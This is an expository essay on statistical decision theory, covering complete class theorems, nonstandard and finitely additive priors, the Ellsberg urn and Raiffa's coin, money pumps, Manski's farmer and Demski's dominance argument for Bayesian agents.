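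Lawrence Brown found in 1971 that the admissibility of a generalised Bayes estimate of normal means depends, under some conditions, on the behaviour of a related random process. When the estimate is the unchanged readings, that process is Brownian motion, the path of a randomly moving particle. In one or two dimensions the particle keeps coming back near its starting point, but in three or more it eventually stops coming back.

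### What holds under which conditions

Wald's early theorems required a *compact* set of states, which for real numbers means closed and bounded, so they don't cover a normal mean that can be any real number. Wald nevertheless described the conditions of his 1947 theorem as weak. Lucien Le Cam, Stein and Brown were among those who later proved theorems for wider sets of problems, often with weaker conclusions. The table simplifies some of the conditions. The finite case and Stein's result both assume that people can randomise.

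| States | Other main conditions | What follows | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | None | Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior | Wald |
| A compact set | Risk varies continuously with the state | Every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior | Wald under stronger conditions, then Duanmu and Roy |
| Normal means | Squared error | Every admissible rule is generalised Bayes | Brown |
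| Any set | Every observation is possible in every state; the loss is strictly convex and grows without limit | Every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules | Wald, Le Cam and Brown in successive versions |
| Any set | The rules are compact in a sense due to Wald, and certain games against Nature have a definite value | A rule is admissible if and only if it meets Stein's condition | Stein |

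A rule can be both generalised Bayes and a limit of Bayes-optimal rules without being admissible, so the results for these two classes hold in only one direction. One example is using the unchanged readings as the estimate in ten dimensions.

Stein's 1955 condition is an exact test of admissibility. For every state and every ε > 0, there must be a prior that gives the state positive probability and under which the rule's expected risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most ε times that probability.

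Taylor's forecast of 0 for a coin meets Stein's condition, even though no full-support prior makes it optimal. For heads, if the prior probability of heads is h, the forecast's expected loss exceeds the minimum by h², which is at most εh whenever h is at most ε. For tails, a prior that gives tails probability 1 makes the excess zero. *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) states that any rule that meets Stein's condition is admissible. The extra assumptions are needed only to prove that every admissible rule meets it.

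### Infinitesimal probabilities

An *infinitesimal* is a nonzero number closer to zero than any positive real number. Nonstandard analysis extends the real numbers to a system that contains infinitesimals and infinite numbers and obeys the same rules of arithmetic. A prior can then give a state an infinitesimal probability where an ordinary prior would have to give it zero.

In the published version of their paper, Duanmu and Roy (2021) apply this to *extended admissible* rules. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule improves on it by at least some fixed amount in every state. They prove that a rule with finite risk in every state is extended admissible if and only if its expected risk, under some nonstandard prior, is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. The theorem requires no compactness or continuity. But it doesn't exclude rules like the one Stein rejected. The unchanged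 readings are extended admissible in ten dimensions, because no rule beats them by a fixed amount everywhere.

Duanmu and colleagues then proved that a rule is admissible if and only if it is optimal among ordinary rules for some nonstandard prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. The theorem assumes that the person can randomise, that the loss has a lower limit, and that risks are finite, as are expected risks under the priors considered. Those priors must include every prior on finitely many states.

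Their proof relies on the finite case. For any finite set of rules, finitely many states are enough to show that no mixture of those rules dominates a given admissible rule, and the finite theorem gives a full-support prior on those states. Nonstandard analysis then provides a *hyperfinite* set of states, which contains every ordinary state but to which theorems about finite sets still apply in the larger number system. The finite theorem therefore gives a prior on the whole set. The converse works as in the finite case, except that the difference in expected risk may be infinitesimal.

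The qualifier "among ordinary rules" is needed because other rules can do better. Suppose the probability of heads, h, is infinitesimal. Forecasting q instead of 0 changes the expected loss by q(q − 2h), which is positive for every ordinary forecast q above 0, so 0 is the best ordinary forecast. Forecasting h would give a lower expected loss, but ordinary rules can't do this because h isn't a real number.

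The flat prior yields x as the estimate in any number of dimensions. By the theorem, some nonstandard prior of the required kind makes x optimal in one or two dimensions, because x is admissible there, but no such prior does so in three or more, where x is inadmissible.

Duanmu and colleagues applied the approach to a problem that statisticians had posed decades earlier. The problem is to estimate the unknown mean shared by two samples of equal size, whose variances are different and also unknown. The Graybill–Deal estimate averages the two sample means and gives more weight to the sample that varies less. Duanmu and colleagues used a prior with an infinitesimal scale to show that this estimate is admissible among those that weight the sample means according to the sample variances alone. Whether it is admissible among all estimates is a harder question, which they describe as open.

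Another way to widen the set of priors is to keep real-valued probabilities but require them to add up only over finite collections of events. Such a *finitely additive* prior can give the whole line probability 1 and every bounded interval probability 0. Heath and Sudderth proved in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* that when the loss is bounded, the extended admissible rules are exactly those that are Bayes-optimal for some finitely additive prior.

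Schervish and colleagues also allow finitely additive randomisation. Their forecaster can then choose p at random so that it is certain to be above one half and certain to be within any given distance of it, which supplies the missing points of the risk set. With both changes, and a loss that is bounded below, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal and the admissible rules form a minimal complete class. The nonconglomerability of the two whole numbers remains, because a finitely additive prior allows those beliefs.

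### Demski's restriction to finite sets

Demski considers only finite sets, and not just for convenience. He writes that the justification for Bayesianism is weaker with unbounded sets, which he thinks could make them interesting.

The dominance argument for using a prior is weaker when estimating a normal mean. Someone who reports a single reading unchanged is using an admissible rule, so the argument gives them no reason to change, but no proper prior makes their rule optimal. One could describe them as having a flat improper prior, but that description also fits someone who reports ten readings unchanged, each of a different mean, and that person could do better in every state.

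A defender of the finite theorem can answer that real scales have limits. If θ is known to be between −10 and 10, reporting x is no longer admissible, because replacing every reading above 10 with 10 never increases the loss and, when θ is 10, cuts the risk from 1 to about one half. Since the possible values now form a compact set and the risks are continuous, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some proper prior. This is a good answer for someone who knows such limits, but it doesn't help someone who has no basis for choosing them.

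Using an instrument with finitely many possible readings does not by itself ensure that every admissible rule is optimal for some ordinary prior. The coin toss has only two possible observations, yet always answering 0 is admissible and is not optimal for any ordinary prior. An infinitesimal prior can justify that rule, but only by putting almost all its weight on infinitesimal values of b, which the original problem did not allow.

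## The Ellsberg urn: how the theorems differ from Savage's

Even in finite problems, a complete class theorem establishes less about a person's probabilities than Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, because it concerns one rule in one problem rather than all of the person's preferences. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that illustrates the difference. Many people's preferences among bets on the urn violate Savage's axioms, yet no alternative dominates their choices.

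### Probabilities from preferences

Savage's result is a *representation theorem*. Anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options as if by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved a theorem of this kind in the 1940s for lotteries, in which every outcome has a known probability, as on a roulette wheel.

Their theorem, in its usual modern form, has four axioms. The person's preferences are *complete*, meaning the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive*, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They are *continuous*, so if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. They also satisfy *independence*, so someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases, and likewise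 for any other chance above zero.

These axioms imply that every outcome has a utility and that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose someone prefers a week by the sea to a week at home, and a week at home to a week in a wet tent. If home is as good to them as a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of the tent, then home has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where the sea is 1 and the tent is 0. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

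Complete preferences are unrelated to complete classes of rules. Someone who can't decide between life as a violinist and life as a surgeon may have incomplete preferences. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the surgeon would make them prefer the surgeon's life. If it doesn't, they neither prefer one life nor find the two equally good.

Savage's theory does not rely on known probabilities. In it, a person ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The ranking covers every possible assignment, including acts that nobody could ever perform. Savage had seven postulates, of which Ellsberg discusses four. The first is that the ranking is complete and transitive. The second, the *sure-thing principle*, is that a person comparing two acts ignores any states in which both have the same outcome. The third, which Ellsberg calls "noncontroversial", corresponds to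 rejecting dominated acts. The fourth is that the size of the prize does not affect which event a person would rather bet on.

The other postulates are more technical. One requires that the person can divide the states into events as improbable as they like, which is impossible with finitely many states. If the states described the weather, for example, they would also have to include something like an endless series of coin tosses. If the person's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, they can be represented as maximising expected utility with exactly one probability distribution over the states and a utility scale that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

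The sure-thing principle is the postulate that matters for the urn. Suppose a bettor prefers to bet on the home side in a football match that fog may cancel. If fog cancels the match, the bookmaker returns the stake on either bet. Now suppose the bookmaker pays back double the stake instead. By the sure-thing principle, the bettor should still prefer the home side, because the change adds the same amount to both bets in the same state. If the bettor knew that fog would cancel the match, they would have no reason to switch to the away side, and if they knew that it wouldn't, they would prefer the home side as before, so they have no reason to switch when they don't know.

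### What goes in and what comes out

Unlike Savage's theorem, a complete class theorem assumes a utility for each action in each state, on a scale where averages make sense, and that the person can randomise. One way to justify such a scale is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which uses gambles with known probabilities, such as coin tosses or die rolls. The complete class theorem then adds a prior over states whose probabilities are not given.

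| | Savage | Complete class theorem, finite case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A preference order over all acts | A utility or loss in each state, and randomisation |
| What the conditions constrain | Every pairwise preference | One rule in one problem |
| Result | A unique probability distribution and a utility scale | At least one prior, which may differ between problems |
| Role of dominance | One requirement among several | The only requirement on the person's choice |

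Someone who follows the forecast in the umbrella problem is using an admissible rule, which is optimal for any prior probability of rain between 1/17 and 1/2. The complete class theorem implies nothing about how they would rank the rules they rejected, or whether they ranked those rules at all. Savage's theorem applies only if they can compare every pair of acts.

The prior also doesn't have to carry over to the next decision. Suppose the same person has to decide whether to hold a picnic tomorrow, and their choice is optimal only if the probability of rain is above 0.8. Each choice is admissible in its own problem, and each has a prior that supports it, but no single probability of rain supports both. Savage's axioms would rule this out if both choices expressed strict preferences. We can criticise the person using dominance alone only if we combine the umbrella and picnic decisions into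 a single problem.

### Thirty red balls and sixty others

Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the color of one ball drawn at random. They choose first between "red" and "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
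| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases they chose the bet with a known chance of winning. Red wins with probability 1/3, while the chance for black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while the chance for "red or yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

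These preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, both bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, $0 in the first pair and $100 in the second. Without the yellow column, the two pairs offer the same choice between red and black. Someone who prefers red in the first pair should therefore prefer red or yellow in the second.

No probabilities fit the preferences either. An expected utility maximiser who prefers betting on red to betting on black must think red more probable than black. If they also prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow, they must think black or yellow more probable than red or yellow. Subtracting the probability of yellow from both makes black more probable than red, which is a contradiction. Changing the utility of $100 doesn't help, since all four bets have the same prize.

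Ellsberg asked people, many of them experts in decision theory, what they would do. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak violated them "cheerfully", and Howard Raiffa violated them but felt guilty and went back to his analysis. Several people, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him, still wanted to keep their preferences after thinking them over in light of the axioms. This was not a controlled experiment, and it can't show how common the preferences are in general. But Savage had offered his postulates as rules that people would want to follow on reflection, so people who reflect and still decline to follow them are relevant evidence.

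Ellsberg's explanation was *ambiguity*, meaning that information about probabilities can be too limited, unreliable or conflicting for people to be very confident in any one estimate. People may then care about how good their information is as well as which event they think is more likely. Preferring the bet with the known chance is now usually called *ambiguity aversion*.

A complete class theorem does not rule out either choice taken by itself. Let b be the number of black balls, and treat each value of b from 0 to 60 as a state. A bet on red is more likely to win than a bet on black when b is below 30 and less likely when b is above 30, so neither bet dominates the other. A bet on red is optimal for any prior under which the average value of b is at most 30. In the second pair, a bet on black or yellow is optimal for any prior under which the average is at least 30.

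Wald's minimax rule, applied to each pair in turn, even recommends the common choices. The worst chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. In the other pair it is 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow. (Ellsberg remarks that his subjects were not using minimax, but he was comparing the worst payoffs, which are $0 for all four bets, rather than the worst chances of winning.)

### Both choices as one policy

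Now suppose the person will make both choices and one ball will settle both bets. Together, the two choices form a policy, and there are four possible policies.

| Bets chosen | Expected number of prizes with b black balls |
|---|---|
| Red; black or yellow | 1 |
| Black; red or yellow | 1 |
| Red; red or yellow | 4/3 − b/90 |
| Black; black or yellow | 2/3 + b/90 |

Someone with the common preferences picks the policy in the first row, whose two bets have chances 1/3 and 2/3 of winning. With the opposite choices, the chances are b/90 and 1 − b/90. Each pair of chances adds up to 1, whatever b is, because each pair of bets covers every colour once. The person therefore wins exactly one prize under either policy, whichever ball comes out.

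The policies in the last two rows win more than one prize on average for some values of b and less than one for others, and no mixture of the four does better for every b. Nothing therefore dominates the common policy, so it must be optimal for some prior. It is optimal for any prior under which the average number of black balls is exactly 30, but under such a prior the person is indifferent between all four policies. A single prior can therefore account for the person's choices but not for the strict preferences behind them.

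Someone who strictly prefers one bet to another should be willing to pay something to switch. Suppose the person starts with one free bet on black and another on red or yellow, and can pay $1 to exchange either bet for the one they prefer to it. Whichever ball is drawn, they end up with $98 if they make both exchanges and $100 if they make neither. Making both exchanges is therefore a dominated policy, assuming only that the person prefers more money to less.

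Either payment alone is admissible, because paying $1 to exchange black for red leaves the person better off if the ball is red, and paying $1 to exchange red or yellow for black or yellow leaves them better off if it is black. If we treat small sums of money as utilities, the first payment makes sense when the probability of black is at most 1/3 − 0.01, and the second when it is at least 1/3 + 0.01.

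It also matters when the person considers their total holdings. Suppose they do so only after paying $1 to exchange black for red. If they keep the bet on red or yellow, they end up with $199 if the ball is red, $99 if it is yellow, and a loss of $1 if it is black. If they pay for the other exchange, they get $98 for certain. Keeping the bet doesn't dominate exchanging it, and a cautious person might well pay. They would then have $2 less than if they had made neither exchange. To avoid that loss, they have to consider both choices before making the first payment.

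A complete class theorem therefore constrains Ellsberg's preferences only when the person evaluates the choices together, as one policy. It gives someone who will face only one of the choices no reason to change their preferences. Savage's axioms forbid the pair of preferences in either case, because they apply to what a person would prefer, whether or not anyone offers the bets. So a defender of the dominance argument needs a further reason to treat separate decisions as parts of one policy.

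### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a person can remove the ambiguity by flipping a coin. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) presents his argument using two urns. One contains 49 white balls and 51 red. The other contains 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. The person can bet on white, green or yellow, and wins if a ball of that colour comes out of its urn.

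People commonly choose white, which wins 49% of the time. But someone who tosses a fair coin and bets on green after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability 50%, whatever the second urn contains. For example, with 80 green balls the chance is half of 80% plus half of 20%. The coin toss therefore dominates the bet on white.

Like the action (2, 2) in Demski's example, white is not optimal for any prior. It would do at least as well as green and yellow only if each of them had a probability of at most 49%, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

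Raiffa's argument is thus an instance of the complete class theorem. Kuzmics (2017) generalizes the argument in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty without known probabilities. Kuzmics considers a "Waldian", who makes decisions as Wald's statistician does. A Waldian's choices, including minimax choices, always fit expected utility, even when their preferences conflict with it.

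With the two urns, someone who judges each option by its worst case values the bet on white at 49%, the bets on green and yellow at 0, and the coin toss at 50%. They choose the coin toss, which is also optimal for a Bayesian who thinks green and yellow are equally likely. Someone who sees only this choice from the full set of options can't tell the two people apart. But the cautious person much prefers the coin toss to a plain bet on green, while the Bayesian is indifferent between them.

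Critics of this argument have asked whether the coin is available, and in Ellsberg's questions it often isn't. He points out in a footnote that he never invited anyone to choose both a colour and an urn freely, and he allowed that people who could might use a coin. In the choice between red and black from the urn with 30 red balls, no mixture dominates red, because if there are no black balls, every mixture has a lower chance of winning than red.

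Even when all the colours are available, the person has to keep to the result of the toss. Suppose the coin comes up heads. The person is now about to bet on green, whose chance of winning is unknown, when they could still bet on white at 49%. If they are averse to ambiguity, they will want to toss again, and the next toss will leave them with the same problem. Kuzmics and his co-authors note that such a person might keep tossing and bet on white in the end.

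A deeper objection is that randomising may not remove ambiguity even for someone who sticks to the result of the toss. One way to evaluate the coin toss is by the chance of winning given the colour of the ball, which is 50% whether the ball is green or yellow. Another is by the chance of winning given the result of the toss. Heads and tails lead to different bets, each with an unknown chance of winning. Someone who values each bet at its worst case, which is 0, and then averages them values the coin toss at 0, well below white.

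The complete class theorem assumes the evaluation by colour from the start, because risk is an average over the randomisation within each state. Someone who evaluates the coin toss by its result rejects that averaging, and the theorem doesn't show that they are wrong. Their position is easier to defend if the coin is tossed before the ball is drawn than if it is tossed afterwards.

Similar assumptions affect how economists test for ambiguity aversion. Experimenters often ask several questions and then pay for one chosen at random. As *Randomize at your own Risk* explains, someone who bets on an event in one question and against it in another has a 50% chance of the prize whether or not the event happens, so the payment method provides a hedge. In Ellsberg's urn, tossing a coin to decide which of the two choices to pay for would give both the common pattern and its opposite a 50% chance of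 winning. This reasoning requires that people consider the questions together and that the uncertainty about the event be settled before the question is chosen at random.

Kuzmics and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each person for only one choice. Some groups chose between white, green and yellow. Others had a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw and place the bet accordingly, so the person could not go back on the result. Some groups watched short videos before choosing. One video explained that the coin option wins half the time whichever ball comes out. The other explained that once the coin has landed, heads or tails, the chance of winning is unknown.

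| Group | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option offered | Chose the coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Video by colour of ball | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Video by result of toss | Not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Without a video, offering the coin didn't significantly change how many people chose white. After both videos, offering it reduced the share from 58% to 23%. The researchers infer that many people accept the dominance argument once they understand it, but still find the bet on white reasonable when they can't commit to a coin. The groups had only about 40 to 60 people each, and the researchers thought of that comparison after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% among people without the coin option could also be chance. Still, 23% chose white even when the coin option dominated it and a video had explained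 why, and no preference that respects dominance can account for their choice.

### Starting with both probability and utility

Savage derives both probability and utility from preferences, whereas the complete class theorem derives a prior from utilities and dominance. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, takes both probability and utility as given and derives the preferences a person should have.

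Easwaran complains that, on the usual reading of theorems like Savage's, the instruction to maximise expected utility gives a person no guidance. On that reading, a person's probabilities and utilities only summarise their preferences, so if their preferences don't maximise expected utility under a given pair of probabilities and utilities, that pair isn't theirs. Easwaran wants the instruction to be advice that a person could fail to follow.

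He starts from a restricted form of dominance, in which a person should prefer an act that has a better outcome in *every* state. He then adds two kinds of indifference. The person should be indifferent between acts that have the same outcomes in corresponding states, if the correspondence preserves probabilities. For example, it shouldn't matter whether the person wins a prize on heads or on tails of a fair coin. The person should also be indifferent to an even trade-off, in which one act is better than another by some amount in some states and worse by the same amount in equally probable states. Finally, he assumes that if A is preferable to B and B is exactly as good as C, then A is preferable to C.

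Suppose a person must choose between a certain 1 unit of utility and a fair coin flip that pays 3 units for heads and nothing for tails. Neither option dominates the other. But moving 1.5 units from heads to tails is an even trade-off, and it turns the gamble into a certain 1.5, which is better than 1 in both states. The person should therefore prefer the gamble, as expected utility theory recommends.

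Easwaran proves that these premises never conflict when utilities are real numbers and probabilities add up in the standard way, even over infinite collections of events. He also proves that they imply that the act with the higher expected utility is preferable whenever utilities have upper and lower limits and the person can divide every event of positive probability into less probable ones. The premises also rank some gambles with infinite expected utility that the standard theory can't compare.

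His form of dominance is weaker than the one in the complete class theorems, which counts an improvement in a single state. It is weaker because the stronger form can conflict with even trade-offs when there are infinitely many states. Suppose someone throws an infinitely thin dart at a line, and we start with a bet that pays nothing. The first step adds 1 to the payoff on the left half, including the midpoint, and subtracts 1 on the rest. The second step subtracts 1 on the left half, excluding the midpoint, and adds 1 on the rest. Both steps are even trade-offs, since the halves are equally probable. Yet the resulting bet pays 2 if the dart hits the exact midpoint and nothing otherwise, which dominates getting nothing in the usual, stronger sense.

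Suppose someone is 99% sure of dry weather but always carries an umbrella. Their rule is admissible, so by the complete class theorem it is optimal for *some* prior, though not for theirs. Dominance alone gives them no reason to use the prior they actually hold. Easwaran's premises do, but only because they include that prior and indifference to even trade-offs.

That indifference is also the premise a critic is most likely to reject. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory in which people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes of a gamble. Someone who does this would see moving 1.5 units from heads to tails as an improvement, so they wouldn't be indifferent. Easwaran suspects that a modified trade-off rule could accommodate Buchak's theory, but he doesn't work one out.

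Easwaran also doesn't start by assuming complete preferences. He considers an urn with an unknown number of black and white balls, and bets of $1 or $2 on either colour. Dominance ranks $2 on black above $1 on black, but it does not compare bets on different colours. Someone who considers the colours interchangeable will be indifferent between equal bets on them, and will therefore prefer $2 on either colour to $1 on the other. Someone who doesn't consider them interchangeable can leave bets on different colours unranked. Easwaran admits that no version of the theory in his paper allows someone to prefer $2 on one colour to $1 on the other while refusing to compare equal bets, although he finds this attitude intuitive.

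## Demski's argument that an agent should be Bayesian

Demski came to the complete class theorem after trying to build decision theory on two better-known arguments and finding the result unsatisfying. He wanted a consequentialist foundation, meaning that the argument for a principle should directly show why the principle matters. Violating the principle should leave someone worse off, not just seem wrong.

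In the first of two earlier posts, Demski complained that the usual foundations are circular. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from known probabilities and derive expected utility, while betting arguments start from something like expected utility and derive the laws of probability. He hoped to justify both at once.

### Dutch books and money pumps

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together are certain to lose money for whoever accepts them. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. Their prices imply probabilities that add up to 120%.

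A *money pump* exploits circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers strawberry ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to vanilla, and vanilla to strawberry. Starting with vanilla, they pay a cent to swap it for chocolate, another to swap the chocolate for strawberry, and a third to swap the strawberry for vanilla. They now have vanilla again and three cents less.

In his second post, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski tried to derive all of decision theory from arguments of these two kinds. His agent ranks propositions, such as "I spend August at the beach". He adds imaginary money and imaginary contracts that pay out if a given proposition is true. A bookmaker offers the agent a series of trades and then reveals whether some of the propositions are true. The bookmaker has a *generalised Dutch book* if the trades never leave the agent better off than if it had not traded,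 and leave it worse off in at least one case.

For example, suppose an agent has a ticket for a week at the beach, which it likes at least as much as a week in the mountains. Suppose it would also pay to swap that ticket for a sealed envelope containing a ticket to one place or the other. If the bookmaker makes the trade, the agent ends up worse off than if it had kept its ticket, whichever ticket is inside. To avoid such losses, the agent must not rank "the beach or the mountains" above both places. An agent that ranks it below both would lose from a similar trade.

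Demski proved that an agent immune to every generalised Dutch book must rank propositions by expected utility, using probabilities that obey the usual laws. The probabilities and utilities may include infinitesimal or infinite numbers. Conversely, an agent that ranks propositions this way can respond to the bookmaker's offers so as to avoid every generalised Dutch book.

Demski had doubts about the result when he published it. The proof relies on a long list of assumptions about money, including that any strict preference is worth paying something for and that enough money can overcome any preference. He worried about "how much contrivance we can throw into the setup" and whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different theory. The agent also has to treat each offer as if it had forgotten the earlier ones, so it can't notice the money pump and refuse to keep trading. He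 considered addressing the argument to the agent's designer instead, but he couldn't explain why a designer should care about these imaginary games in particular.

By 2018 this doubt had become his main objection. Demski now thought people had no purely consequentialist reason to make their real decisions consistent with their choices in a thought experiment. Someone whose betting prices add up to 120% loses nothing if nobody offers them both tickets. They could also have beliefs without being willing to bet on them. He agreed with the many philosophers who think a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency in a person's beliefs, rather than a loss the person has reason to fear.

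He still found both arguments useful in practice. Hypothetical bets can persuade people to express their beliefs as probabilities. Someone with circular preferences among ice cream flavors who keeps changing their mind will never get any ice cream, even if swapping is free.

Some philosophers trust money pumps more than Demski does. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) claims that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, with a weaker case for continuity. Demski had carried out a similar programme and found it unsatisfactory, so they disagree partly about whether a loss in a hypothetical series of trades is a reason to change one's preferences now.

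### An option that is better in every state

The complete class argument uses only the agent's own losses in the decision it faces, so it doesn't require a bookmaker. For example, someone who acts against the weather forecast would have a lower risk in either kind of weather if they followed it.

A Dutch book argument shows that someone could take an irrational agent's money, whereas a dominance argument shows that the agent could have something better by its own standards. Demski describes this as the difference between exploiting the agent and helping it. He was also interested in teaching people to reason well, and thought an argument that gives real reasons to be rational should help with that.

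Dutch book arguments usually defend only the use of probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's survey *On expected utility, part 4* (2022), which discusses them alongside the complete class theorem, notes that the theorem also supports maximising expected utility more broadly.

### Manski's farmer

The economist Charles Manski agrees with Demski about hypothetical choices. In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, Manski (2008) argues that advice to a decision maker should concern only the choice they actually face, a principle he calls "respect for actuality". Savage's axioms violate this principle because they require consistency across choices that the person may never face. Manski also dismisses the money pump as a story about a "strangely memoriless and myopic" trader. Someone who knows that more offers are coming should evaluate the whole series as a single choice.

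Manski thinks that if a person doesn't know the probabilities of the states, the only advice that deserves universal acceptance is not to choose a dominated action. If the person does know them, he adds that they should avoid *stochastically dominated* actions. One action stochastically dominates another if its chance of yielding welfare at or below a given level is never higher, and is lower for at least one level. Manski accepts maximising expected utility, but he also accepts maximising the median outcome.

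*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) takes a similar view and proposes stochastic dominance as a sufficient criterion of rational choice under uncertainty. This criterion is an alternative to expected utility theory that is meant to recover many of the same practical conclusions from weaker assumptions.

Manski illustrates his position with a farmer who has three fields. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first field, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. The year will be good for either corn or soy. The crop that suits the year earns 2 per field, the other crop loses 1, and an unplanted field earns 0. Of the eight possible plans, six are undominated.

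| Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Total profit, corn year | Total profit, soy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Soy | Fallow | 1 | 1 |
| Soy | Fallow | Corn | 1 | 1 |
| Corn | Soy | Corn | 3 | 0 |
| Soy | Soy | Corn | 0 | 3 |
| Corn | Fallow | Corn | 4 | −2 |
| Soy | Soy | Fallow | −2 | 4 |

Under the plan in the top row, the farmer chooses corn over soy, soy over fallow, and fallow over corn. These choices are intransitive, yet Manski considers the plan rational. It spreads the risk and guarantees a profit of 1, while every plan outside the first two rows could earn nothing or lose money.

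Demski accepts most of this. By his account, Manski's *Actualist rationality* (2011), the journal article that makes the same case as the 2008 working paper, dismisses the complete class theorem as yet another bad argument. The working paper doesn't discuss the theorem. Demski replies that the theorem addresses Manski's concerns "almost precisely". It starts from dominance, which Manski accepts, and applies it to the actual choice.

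The farmer example shows how much this reply depends on randomising. Suppose the farmer can toss a fair coin to choose between the plans that earn (3, 0) and (0, 3). The average profit is then 1.5 in either kind of year, which beats the guaranteed 1. If the farmer values average profit, both intransitive plans are dominated, as (2, 2) was in Demski's example, and no prior makes either optimal.

But the coin toss gives the farmer an even chance of earning nothing, so it does not stochastically dominate a guaranteed profit of 1. Manski's criteria therefore permit the intransitive plans even when the farmer can toss a coin. To rule them out, Demski must assume that the farmer judges a gamble by its average, and the usual reasons for doing that are the axioms about hypothetical choices that Manski rejects.

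The theorem also does not guarantee that the choices in separate fields are transitive. Suppose the farmer cares only about keeping the farm, and will lose it unless total profit is at least 1. The two intransitive plans save the farm in either kind of year, and each of the other plans saves it in only one. A Bayesian with these utilities would choose an intransitive plan whatever their prior. The prior is applied to the plan's total result, and the farmer need not value each field separately.

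A rule can also be optimal for a prior that nobody used to choose it. Jessica Taylor raised this difficulty in the comments on Demski's post, mainly about groups, and added that it also applies to Bayesianism. The theorem shows that a person's choice can be *rationalised* as maximising expected utility, but the person may have made it in another way. Demski basically agreed and said he would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the comparison with groups would lead to.

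Manski can therefore accept the theorem and still deny that expected utility has special status. A farmer who values average profit and wants the best worst case will toss the coin, and a Bayesian who thinks the two kinds of year are equally likely may toss it too. The theorem gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's method.

### Putting the errors into the state

Demski then tries to remove assumptions from the theorem itself. The ordinary version starts with likelihoods, such as a hint that is right 80% of the time, and he points out that an argument for using probabilities shouldn't assume the agent already has some.

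Demski solves this by making any error part of the state. Each state then specifies both the temperature and the thermometer's reading, so a temperature of zero with a reading of zero is one state, and a temperature of zero with a reading of one degree is another. Every likelihood is now 0 or 1. The theorem already covers this special case, and he adds that the change doesn't limit what one can describe.

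That is true, but the change affects which rules dominate which. In the earlier example, the prize was in box A or box B, the hint was right 80% of the time, and following the hint dominated doing the opposite. Including the hint in the state gives four states, with the following losses.

| Rule | Prize in A, hint A | Prize in A, hint B | Prize in B, hint A | Prize in B, hint B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
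| Always choose A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the hint | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Following the hint no longer dominates doing the opposite, because it does worse in the two states where the hint is wrong. No rule dominates any other, because a dominating rule would have a lower total than the rule it dominated, and every row adds up to 2. This is also true of randomised rules, since whatever a person gains by choosing A more often after a given hint if the prize is in A, they lose if it is in B.

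Every rule is therefore admissible and is optimal for the prior that gives each state a probability of one quarter. Someone with that prior considers the hint worthless. To justify following it, they need a prior that gives more weight to the states where the hint is right, such as 0.4 for each of those and 0.1 for each of the others. That prior again makes the hint 80% likely to be right, and dominance gives no reason to prefer it to a prior in which the hint is usually wrong.

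A run of hints doesn't help either, because each state can specify the whole run. If every run is possible wherever the prize is, the same cancellation occurs for each run. Dominance still requires the person to learn from evidence that cannot mislead, but it no longer gives them any reason to learn from evidence that is only usually right. For example, if the two states with a wrong hint are impossible, following the hint never loses and dominates every other rule.

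The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised a related worry in an earlier forum comment. He wrote that if each pair of a world and an observation counts as a possible world, the set of priors is so large that for any decision, some prior justifies it. In the boxes example, if a prior splits all its weight between the two states where the hint is wrong, the best rule is to do the opposite of the hint.

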